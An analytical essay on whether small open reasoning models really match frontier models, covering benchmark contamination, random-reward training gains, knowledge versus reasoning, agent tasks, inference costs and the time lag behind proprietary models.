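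In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorised problems directly by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could continue it word for word. Given only the opening of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

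The table gives the share of problems, in per cent, that each model completed exactly from the first 60 per cent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly from these incomplete versions, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. Such results are very hard to explain without memorisation. They cast serious doubt on MATH-500 as a test for Qwen models, and somewhat less on AIME 2024, where the specialised model completed 6 of the 30 problems.

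The study tested ordinary Qwen models, not the reasoning models that developers built from them. DeepSeek's Llama students suggest that memorisation in the base model was not the main cause of the high scores. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the AIME 2024 problems, yet the 8B student that DeepSeek made from it scored 50.4 on that exam, against 55.5 for the 7B Qwen student. Unless test problems slipped into the training examples that R1 wrote, the Llama student beat o1-preview's 44.6 without having seen the exam.

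### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. A higher MATH-500 score for this model is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning taught it any mathematics.

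Part of the gain comes from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are in the standard chat layout, and that much of the apparent gain from training disappears when the comparison omits it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward study, reports that a meaningless prompt alone raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the latter gets a few worked examples in the prompt.

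The rest may come from the limit that GRPO places on each update. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out over time. But once the probability has risen or fallen by, say, 20 per cent, GRPO blocks further pushes in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it to 1.02. It can reach only the lower limit, where downward pushes are blocked, so on balance it becomes more probable. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits and gets no such advantage. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

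Researchers disagree about which tendency matters. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write code as it reasons, which correlates with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of the co-authors, reports that the share of responses with code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 during training with such rewards.

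Wu and colleagues think the model was recalling memorised answers. To test this, they randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and collapsed when the correct rewards were inverted.

This result is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it, because long decimal arithmetic is very different from competition problems, and a habit that helps on MATH-500 may be useless for it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper argues that its training data were not contaminated, since none of the data sets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math.

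Later evidence also suggests that memorisation is not enough as a general explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model from outside the Qwen family, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, although there was no problem to remember. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, considers the question open and notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

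Whether the cause was memorization, code or layout, MATH-500 scores can rise by 20 points for reasons unrelated to learning mathematics. Matching o1-preview on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of a Qwen model's mathematical ability, especially if the model was built on Qwen2.5-Math.

### Exams that came after the model

The best evidence against these doubts is a good score on an exam written after the developer finished the model. R1 has one, 70.0 on AIME 2025, but it is not a small model. Two small models, s1.1 and the 32B model that Hu and colleagues distilled from R1, each scored 50.0 on the same exam. Alibaba had published their base models months before the exam, and the questions used for their later training were also older than the exam. Both scores are higher than the 44.6 that o1-preview got on AIME 2024, which may have been in its training data.

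The AIME 2026 results are even better evidence. Xu and colleagues list scores for several small models whose developers published the weights in 2025, well before the exam.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | 7 billion | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7 billion | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 68.4 | 73.6 |
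| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 20 billion | 91.7 | 90.2 |

If these models had relied on memorised problems, their scores should have fallen on the new exam, but three of the five rose. The 2026 exam may have been easier, and the scores come from different reports and leaderboards, but an easier exam is unlikely to explain the whole gap between o1-preview's 44.6 and scores of 74 to 90.

gpt-oss-20b's scores in MathArena's independent tests were close to the developers' figures. It scored 89.2 on AIME 2025, 75.0 on HMMT and 85.0 on a contest at Brown University, each within 3 points of the score in Xu and colleagues' table. The top 1 per cent of human contestants scored 84.4 on AIME and 66.8 on HMMT. The models ranked similarly across contests, which would be unlikely if memorised AIME problems accounted for most of the differences between their scores.

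Weibo's team tested VibeThinker-3B's programming on eight contests that the practice website LeetCode ran between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model attempted 32 problems four times each in Python, and 123 of its 128 submissions passed the site's hidden tests. Four of the five failures came in one contest. Eight of the 14 models compared, including VibeThinker-3B, got exactly 12 of 16 in that contest, probably because there was one problem that none of the eight ever solved.

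This is good evidence against memorisation, although the team does not say when it finished training, and it published its report only two weeks after the last contest. It is much weaker evidence that VibeThinker-3B equals the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 122 of 128 submissions and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of them. With only 32 problems, most of which the best models always solve, a difference of one submission means nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 111, fewer than the small GPT-5 mini, so the ranking is a poor guide to general programming ability.

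Another 3-billion-parameter model did similarly well on earlier LeetCode contests. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that the model solved 17 of 20 problems, while Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-32B solved 10. These figures also come from the model's developers, but they make it less likely that VibeThinker's result was a fluke.

### Which matches hold up

The table applies these checks to the main claims.

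| Model | Claimed match | Deciding evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 14B and 32B students | o1-preview on AIME 2024 | Leads of 25 and 28 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | o1-preview on AIME 2024 | 52.3 in the independent retest | Probably |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | o1 on AIME 2024 | 1.8 points below o1's lower score | The exam is too short to tell |
| s1 | o1-preview on AIME 2024 | One answer per problem, and two problems gained by forcing | Unproven |
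| QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview on AIME 2024 | Far worse on the 2025 exam than its 2024 score implied | No |
| DeepScaleR | o1-preview on AIME 2024 | 37.0 in the independent retest | No |
| DeepScaleR | o1-preview on MATH-500 | Same score in the retest, but a base model that had memorised problems | The score does, but it is weak evidence |
| gpt-oss-20b | o1 in contest mathematics | 90.2 on an exam held after its release | Yes |
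| VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026 | Weibo's own tests, supported by its results on new programming contests | Plausible, but needs an outside test |

The claims that fail are mostly the more striking ones, about very small or very early models. DeepScaleR may have fallen short of o1-preview on AIME 2024, but within a year several developers had published models with 4 to 7 billion parameters that scored above 75 on an exam that could not have been in their training data.

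## What do small reasoning models still lack?

Contest mathematics requires few facts, and each problem ends in an answer that a program can check. Much of what people want from a language model depends on specialised knowledge, or on dozens of steps in which the model searches, edits files and runs programs. The small reasoning models of early 2025 did much worse at such tasks than one would expect from their AIME scores. Some later small models do far better, so at least part of the early models' weakness came from their training rather than their size.

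### Science questions

On the science test GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 73.3 per cent, DeepSeek's 32B student 62.1, s1 59.6 and DeepSeek's 1.5B student 33.8. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s) / 4

By this formula, o1-preview could answer 64 per cent of the science questions without guessing, the 32B student 49 per cent, s1 46 per cent and the 1.5B student 12 per cent. These shares are rough, because models can often rule out an option or two. Still, the 1.5B student seems able to answer few of the science questions, though it solved 83.9 per cent of MATH-500.

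Further mathematics training barely improved the 1.5B student's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026), a study of how to shorten chains of thought, reports a score of 36.5 for DeepScaleR, the student after that training. This is less than 3 points above the score DeepSeek reported for the student before it, and different groups ran the two tests.

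### Recalling facts and working things out

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 helps to separate knowledge from reasoning, because the two share a base model but R1 learned to reason at length. The table also includes two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller reasoning model o1-mini. All scores are percentages from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Test | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
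| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 9.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 49.9 | 60.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 38.2 | 7.0 |
| FRAMES (questions about long documents) | 73.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 41.6 |

Thinking longer can't supply facts that a model never stored, such as a birthday or a place name. DeepSeek's R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME, a math test, but only 5 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, the score fell from 68.0 to 63.7.

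Thinking longer may help a model recall facts it has already stored. R1-Zero, which was trained from its base model using only reinforcement learning, scored 30.3 on SimpleQA, while the base model scored 20.1. That training was not meant to add facts. R1-Zero may have learned to list several candidate answers and reject those that don't fit, but base models also lose points by answering in the wrong form, which could explain some of the gain. An intermediate version of R1 scored only 17.8, so a SimpleQA score depends on how a model has learned to respond as well as on what it knows.

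GPT-4o and o1-mini differ even more. GPT-4o correctly answered more than five times as many SimpleQA questions as o1-mini, but only about a seventh as many AIME problems. o1-mini scored 10 points higher on GPQA Diamond. GPQA therefore tests a mixture of knowledge and reasoning, and we can't tell from a low score which one a model lacks.

### Does reasoning take up less room than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues on Weibo's VibeThinker team propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain this pattern. They argue that solving checkable problems relies on a few recurring operations: searching, testing conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can learn these once and reuse them on any problem, so they fit into few parameters. Facts don't share structure in this way. Long division works the same for every pair of numbers, but a model has to store each compound's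 melting point separately. If they are right, broad knowledge requires many parameters however good the training is.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters holds at most 750 megabytes, and one with 671 billion holds about 168 gigabytes. But they also estimated that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about a thousand times, and stored half as much with far fewer repetitions. A small model may therefore lack a rare fact because the fact appeared too rarely in its training data, even when the model has room to store it.

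The VibeThinker team's main evidence is its 3B model, which matches DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026 but scores 12 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The table shows percentage scores from the team's report.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 20 billion | 90.2 | 71.5 |
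| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

The two large models do have the highest GPQA scores. Among the five small ones, size predicts very little. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points, or twelve questions, with only a billion more parameters, and it also beats two models that are five and seven times its size. (The report lists a still higher 81.9 for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. That looks like a copying error, since Microsoft itself reported about 69 on GPQA Diamond and 81.9 on a mathematics test.)

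Differences in pretraining data are a more likely reason for the gap between the 3B and 4B models. The VibeThinker team started from a Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had specialised for programming, whereas Qwen3.5-4B is a newer general model. Two of the small models in the table scored above o1-preview's 73.3, a level that no small model came near in early 2025. Qwen3.5-4B leads by only six questions and Gemma by eleven, and the scores come from different testers, but much of the original gap between small models and o1-preview has clearly closed.

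Better evidence for the hypothesis is that extra computation helped VibeThinker-3B much more in mathematics than in science. With the team's method of writing 32 solutions and checking the main claims in each, the share of wrong answers fell from 8.6 to 3.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a cut of three fifths, but only from 29.8 to 27.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a cut of less than a tenth. We would expect this if most of the mathematical errors were slips and most of the science errors came from missing knowledge. GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice format may account for some of the difference, though, because with only three wrong options, wrong solutions are more likely to share an answer, which can then win the vote among the 32.

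DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models allow a partial test of whether knowledge needs parameters much more than reasoning does, because they were all trained on the same examples. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 17 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on GPQA Diamond. Going from 14 to 32 billion added about 3 points on each. If the hypothesis were right, GPQA should have gained more at the larger sizes. Majority voting erased the gap between the 7B and 32B models on AIME, which fits the hypothesis, but DeepSeek published no majority-voting result for GPQA.

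The claim about reasoning also has a problem. On OJBench, a harder set of contest programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scores 38.6, against 48.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 58.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Programs can check these answers too, so under that claim a compact model should be able to keep up. Either 3 billion parameters are too few for the hardest problems or the training did not go far enough.

In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that the VibeThinker team did not test each training step separately, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. A proper test of the hypothesis would train models of several sizes on identical data and compare their scores on a pure recall test, such as SimpleQA, with their scores on a reasoning test that requires no special knowledge. The VibeThinker report's only knowledge test is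 GPQA Diamond.

A small model can't hold as many facts as a large one, and thinking longer won't supply the missing facts. The evidence does not show that size explains VibeThinker's GPQA score, or that 3 billion parameters are enough for frontier-level reasoning in general.

### When the model can look things up

If missing facts are the main weakness, supplying them should let a small model catch up. The FRAMES results support this. Each question combines information from several Wikipedia articles, and the model receives their text. o1-mini answered only 7.0 per cent of the SimpleQA questions from memory, but scored 76.9 on FRAMES, within 4 points of GPT-4o and ahead of V3. OpenAI has never published o1-mini's size, so it is only a rough proxy for a small open model.

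A model that is given the right articles has an easier task than one that must find them, because searching also takes knowledge. The model has to know what to search for and recognise a relevant page. Small models can learn some of this. Nanbeige4.1-3B was trained for web research, and its developers report that it can work through as many as 600 tool calls on one problem.

Search is less likely to make up for missing expertise. When GPQA was introduced in 2023, skilled people from other fields scored only 34 per cent on its questions, despite having unrestricted web access and typically spending over half an hour on each. They could read the relevant facts but often couldn't tell how to apply them. DeepSeek expects web access to raise R1's GPQA score substantially, but R1 is a large model that already knows much of the background. It should gain more from a search than a 3B model that also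 has to look up the basic concepts.

### Long tasks with tools

R1's gains in mathematics did not extend far into practical programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs that developers reported in real Python projects, R1 scored 49.2, 7 points above V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8, though it was not a reasoning model and solved only 16.0 per cent of the AIME problems. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, o1-mini scored 32.9, below V3's 49.6.

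R1 has 671 billion parameters, so size can't explain its weakness on software projects. DeepSeek attributes the weakness to training. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts, and checking a change to a software project takes much longer than comparing two integers, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The original R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and some newer small models have the same gap. VibeThinker-3B follows written instructions well, but according to Raschka, its developers state that they did not train it to call tools or to program as an agent, which means carrying out a task by itself over many steps.

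Lower reliability also matters more on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of its attempts, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time finishes fewer than 1 per cent. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the effect is usually milder. But voting, which raised the 7B student's score on AIME, is hard to apply when every step changes the files that the next step depends on.

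Developers have since trained small models for this work. The Decoder article *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, beat a predecessor fifteen times its size on every coding test the company used.

### Small models on broad indices

The company Artificial Analysis runs many tests on each model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Small models could therefore no longer raise their index scores by doing well on the math and coding tests that had made them famous.

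In version 4.1, released in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave half the weight to agent tasks: 20 per cent to office work such as producing documents and spreadsheets, 16 per cent to command-line tasks and 14 per cent to customer service for a bank. GPQA counted for only 6 per cent.

A small model did surprisingly well on this mixture. In a minor update on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. Eleven days later, Willison reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52. Two of the leading open models, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, scored only one point higher. A model that failed every agent task could score at most 50, even if it were perfect at everything else, so Qwen3.8 27B must be able to do a good deal of agent work. Its score is also strong evidence that a model that fits on a home graphics card can be useful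 for more than mathematics.

Results for most other small models are much lower, but they come from a newer version of the index. In version 5.0, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter, as Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, explains. The December announcement Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gives these scores:

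| Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 6 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 11 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion | 14 |

Like R1, MiniCPM5-15B uses only some of its parameters, 2.77 billion, for each token. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, another open-weight model, scores 20. The announcement doesn't compare these scores with a frontier model's, and subtracting 11 from Claude Opus 5's 63 would be misleading because the 63 comes from a version of the benchmark with different tests and weights. The August scores of 52 and 63 are a fairer comparison, though the small model in that comparison is unusually strong. In the December scores, MiniCPM5-15B gets almost twice Muse Glimmer's score with half the parameters, which shows how much small models differ.

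Factual recall is still poor in this group. Artificial Analysis tests it with AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers and deducts points for wrong ones. MiniCPM5-15B scores −2, Qwen3.8 27B −6 and the K2 Horizon model −11, so all three give more wrong answers than right ones. A model can avoid deductions by declining to answer, so the top score of the smallest model doesn't mean it knows the most. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10 per cent of the current index's total weight to accuracy on this test and 5 per cent to avoiding made-up answers.

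### What long thinking costs

Small models use less computation per token but often write far more tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a 3B model that writes 60,000 tokens uses about as much as a 60B model that writes 3,000. The 3B model's weights still need only a twentieth of the memory, which is why it can run on a home computer.

MiniCPM5-15B writes an average of 84,000 tokens per index task, about ten times as many as R1 averaged on contest problems. Artificial Analysis calls this efficient because the K2 Horizon model with 36 billion parameters writes 96,000 tokens and the one with 7 billion writes 99,000. On its developer's servers, MiniCPM5-15B takes 10.2 minutes per task. Inkling 2 Mini takes 14.5 minutes, and another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, takes 29.4 minutes.

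A compressed 32B model that needs 16 milliseconds per token on a home graphics card takes about 22 minutes to write 84,000 tokens. MiniCPM5-15B at the same compression can be several times faster because the card reads less than a tenth as much data per token.

Long chains also take up memory. Hugging Face's *VibeThinker 3B MLX*, a page with a copy of VibeThinker-3B's documentation, recommends a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for very hard problems. Across the model's 36 layers, the program stores 18,432 intermediate values per token, or about 37 kilobytes. A chain of 100,000 tokens needs 3.7 GB on top of the 6 GB for the uncompressed weights. This is manageable for one chain, but the method with 32 solutions requires either 32 times as much memory for the chains or a much longer wait. It gained less than 3 points on GPQA Diamond.

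Much of this thinking may be unnecessary. *Reasoning as Compression* tested DeepScaleR both unmodified and in a version that other researchers had trained to keep to a set length. On GPQA, the length-trained version used an average of 3,125 tokens per question instead of 7,445 and scored 37.9 instead of 36.5. On LiveCodeBench, it used 4,612 tokens per problem instead of 11,403 and scored 17.5 instead of 18.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

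## How long did frontier reasoning scores take to reach small open models?

The lag depends on what we measure and the date we count from. DeepSeek released its 32-billion-parameter student 130 days after o1-preview, and the student beat o1-preview on AIME 2024 by 28 points. On the science test GPQA Diamond, a small model took 306 days to reach o1-preview's score. On an index that combines many tests, small models took 327 days to reach o1-preview's score and well over a year to reach o1's.

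### Defining the lag

If an open model with score S comes out on date D, then

lag = D − T

where T is the date on which a proprietary model first scored S or higher. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the gap this way and adds a caution. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model by then scored 60. A short lag can therefore go with a large difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped.

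Jumps at the frontier also make the lag sensitive to small differences in score. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8, o1-mini 136.6 and the next frontier model, o1, 142.7. By the strict definition, gpt-oss-20b's lag runs from o1's release and is 231 days. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 0.2 points less, the lag would run from o1-mini's release and be 327 days. The margin of error on gpt-oss-20b's score is about 12 points wide, which is too wide to tell which lag is right.

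The lag depends just as much on the choice of test. QwQ-32B-Preview reached o1-mini's score on MATH-500 76 days after o1-mini's release. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model reached o1-mini's scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond after 130 days, and QwQ-32B reached o1-mini's score on the Artificial Analysis index after 174 days.

A stricter size limit usually lengthens the lag. With a limit of 40 billion parameters, a small model matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond after 130 days. With a limit of 28 billion, the first match in Epoch AI's data is LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, after 188 days. The limit matters less for AIME, where DeepSeek's 7B student passed o1-preview on the same day as its 32B student. Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B also passed o1-preview easily, but only in November 2025, fourteen months after o1-preview came out.

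The delay also depends on which o1 date we count from. OpenAI published o1's first scores on 12 September 2024. It released the finished model in ChatGPT on 5 December, the date on its safety report (OpenAI, 2024), and began giving developers access on 17 December. QwQ-32B, which scored 0.3 points above o1's higher AIME figure, came out 174, 90 and 78 days after these dates, respectively. OpenAI announced its next large reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, in April 2025, a longer gap than o1's.

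Nobody outside the companies knows when these models first existed, and Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers of open models also keep their work private for a while, so counting from release to release at least treats both sides alike. Release dates are the right measure of when the public gets an ability. Counting from the date a frontier developer first reached a score privately would better measure how much warning it has before others can do the same, and that lag is longer by an unknown amount.

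### The matches, by date

The first table lists the tests on which each small model matched or beat o1-preview or o1-mini. It counts days from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released both.

| Small model | Weights public | Days | Where it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 | o1-preview on AIME 2024, but probably through contamination; o1-mini on MATH-500 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | 10 January 2025 | 120 | o1-preview on AIME 2024, only by the lower of its published scores |
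| DeepSeek's 32B student | 20 January 2025 | 130 | o1-preview on AIME 2024; o1-mini on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench |
| s1 | 31 January 2025 | 141 | o1-preview on AIME 2024, unproven |
| QwQ-32B | 5 March 2025 | 174 | o1-mini on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and the Artificial Analysis index |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 15 July 2025 | 306 | o1-preview on GPQA Diamond |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 327 | o1-preview and o1-mini on Epoch AI's index |

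News coverage in November 2024 suggested a lag of 76 days. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* reported that QwQ-32B-Preview appeared to match OpenAI's models in some areas and sometimes beat them. According to Willison, it was available as a 20 GB download on the day of its release. Because of the likely contamination, I would instead measure the lag to the release of DeepSeek's student models, which puts the first solid match in competition mathematics at 130 days.

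The 306-day figure for GPQA Diamond is less certain because EXAONE 4.0 leads o1-preview by only 0.7 points, which is one or two questions, and different testers produced the two scores. DeepSeek's student model was clearly still behind in January, by 11 points.

The second table counts from later OpenAI models, o1 (5 December 2024) and o3-mini (31 January 2025). For each score, it lists the first small open model to match it in data published by Epoch AI and the developers. For contest mathematics, that model is gpt-oss-20b, though another small open model may have matched the score earlier.

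| Earlier model | Test | Small model that matched it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B | 90 |
| o1 | Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 236 |
| o1 | Contest mathematics, on newer exams | gpt-oss-20b | 243 |
| o1 | Epoch AI's index | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 495 |
| o3-mini | MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 165 |
| o3-mini | Contest mathematics | gpt-oss-20b | 186 |
| o3-mini | Epoch AI's index | Gemma 4 31B | 426 |

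The lags on Epoch AI's index are upper limits because the index covers few small models. It has no scores for QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's distilled models or EXAONE 4.0, or for any small open model released after gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and before early 2026. A model missing from the index may have matched o1 well before April 2026.

### What gpt-oss-20b matched

OpenAI presented gpt-oss-20b, its first small open reasoning model, as similar to o3-mini on common benchmarks. The model is a useful check on the lag because the same company trained both it and the earlier models whose scores it caught up with. The table compares it with three earlier OpenAI models, using data from Epoch AI for the first four rows and from the Epoch AI index for the last. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. The website LM Arena calculates chess-style ratings from visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous answers.

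| Test | o1-mini | o1 | o3-mini, high effort | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 60 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 43 | 52 | 55 | 49 |
| LM Arena rating | 1335 | 1398 | 1363 | 1330 |
| Epoch AI's index | 136.6 | 142.7 | 141.5 | 136.8 |

On these measures, gpt-oss-20b matches o1-mini, which is eleven months older, but is clearly behind o3-mini. The evidence for OpenAI's claim is much stronger in contest mathematics. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent on AIME 2024 at high effort, and gpt-oss-20b scored 89.2 per cent on AIME 2025 in MathArena's independent tests. The exams are different, but nothing suggests that gpt-oss-20b is far behind o3-mini.

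Reasoning effort accounts for some of the contrast. The VibeThinker paper lists gpt-oss-20b at 71.5 on GPQA Diamond with high effort, compared with 62 in the table. Using the higher score narrows the gap to o1 from 13 points to 3.5. Changing a test setting can therefore shift the estimated lag between the same two models by months.

### Epoch AI's study of home graphics cards

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card took to catch up with the frontier. They compared the best such models since October 2023 with the best models of any kind, which is a better basis for a general figure than any one pair of models.

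They first worked out how large a model each card can hold:

memory = weights + stored values for the text so far + overhead

If each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, a text of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB and overhead takes 2 GiB, the 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 one with about 40 billion. (A GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB.) The study rounded the first limit up to 28 billion. Where a model had several scores, the study preferred those from Artificial Analysis, then its own, then developers' figures, which tend to be slightly higher.

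For each measure, the lag is the average distance between two straight lines, one fitted to the best small models' scores over time and the other to the frontier models' scores.

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 |

The usual summary of 6 to 12 months comes from the ends of this table. The first three rows are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index at the time included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The averages also include nearly a year of models released before o1-preview, so they measure how quickly small models catch up in general rather than how quickly they learned to reason.

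Individual cases can differ a lot from the average. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond in a little over four months. When the study appeared, more than eight months after o1's release, no small model in it had matched o1's 75 per cent, although EXAONE 4.0 was only a point short.

Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Their results fit this, since the longest lag is on LM Arena, where visitors ask their own questions and developers can't train on a known exam. But the lag there could also be longer because visitors reward knowledge and clear writing, which long reasoning does little to improve.

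The size limits are also open to question, because the study allows far more memory for stored values than DeepSeek's 32B student and QwQ-32B need. For chains of 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000, it puts the stored values at about 15 GiB. By the same formula, that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the larger card, too few for either model. But both models were built from Qwen2.5-32B, which stores 131,072 values per token, so 20,000 tokens take about 2.6 GB at one byte per value. With the compressed weights and overhead, the total is just over 22 GB, which fits even on the older card.

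### A rough update

The study is more than a year old, and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its own work up to November 2026, includes no newer study on home graphics cards. Two more recent small models give some idea of what has happened since.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 145.0 on the Epoch AI index. The first proprietary model to score that high was o3, released almost exactly a year earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 by 17 August 2026. By yaroslavvb's count, no proprietary model had reached even 51 before GPT-5.4 in March, so the lag was at most five and a half months. Artificial Analysis made minor changes to its index in between, which could shift a score by a point or so.

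In 2026, small open models still took roughly half a year to a year to reach frontier reasoning scores, depending on the index. The difference between the two indices is larger than any change over time that we could detect. Both figures are for the best small models available, not typical ones.

### Open models of any size

Larger open models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on its index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening from October 2025, when Epoch AI put the lag at three months and the gap at 7 points.

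The four-month lag may understate the gap. The 8-point gap is about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two time spans differ partly because frontier scores rise in jumps. If an open model scores slightly higher than GPT-5, the definition counts its lag from the later release date of GPT-5's successor, because no model in between exists to compare it with.

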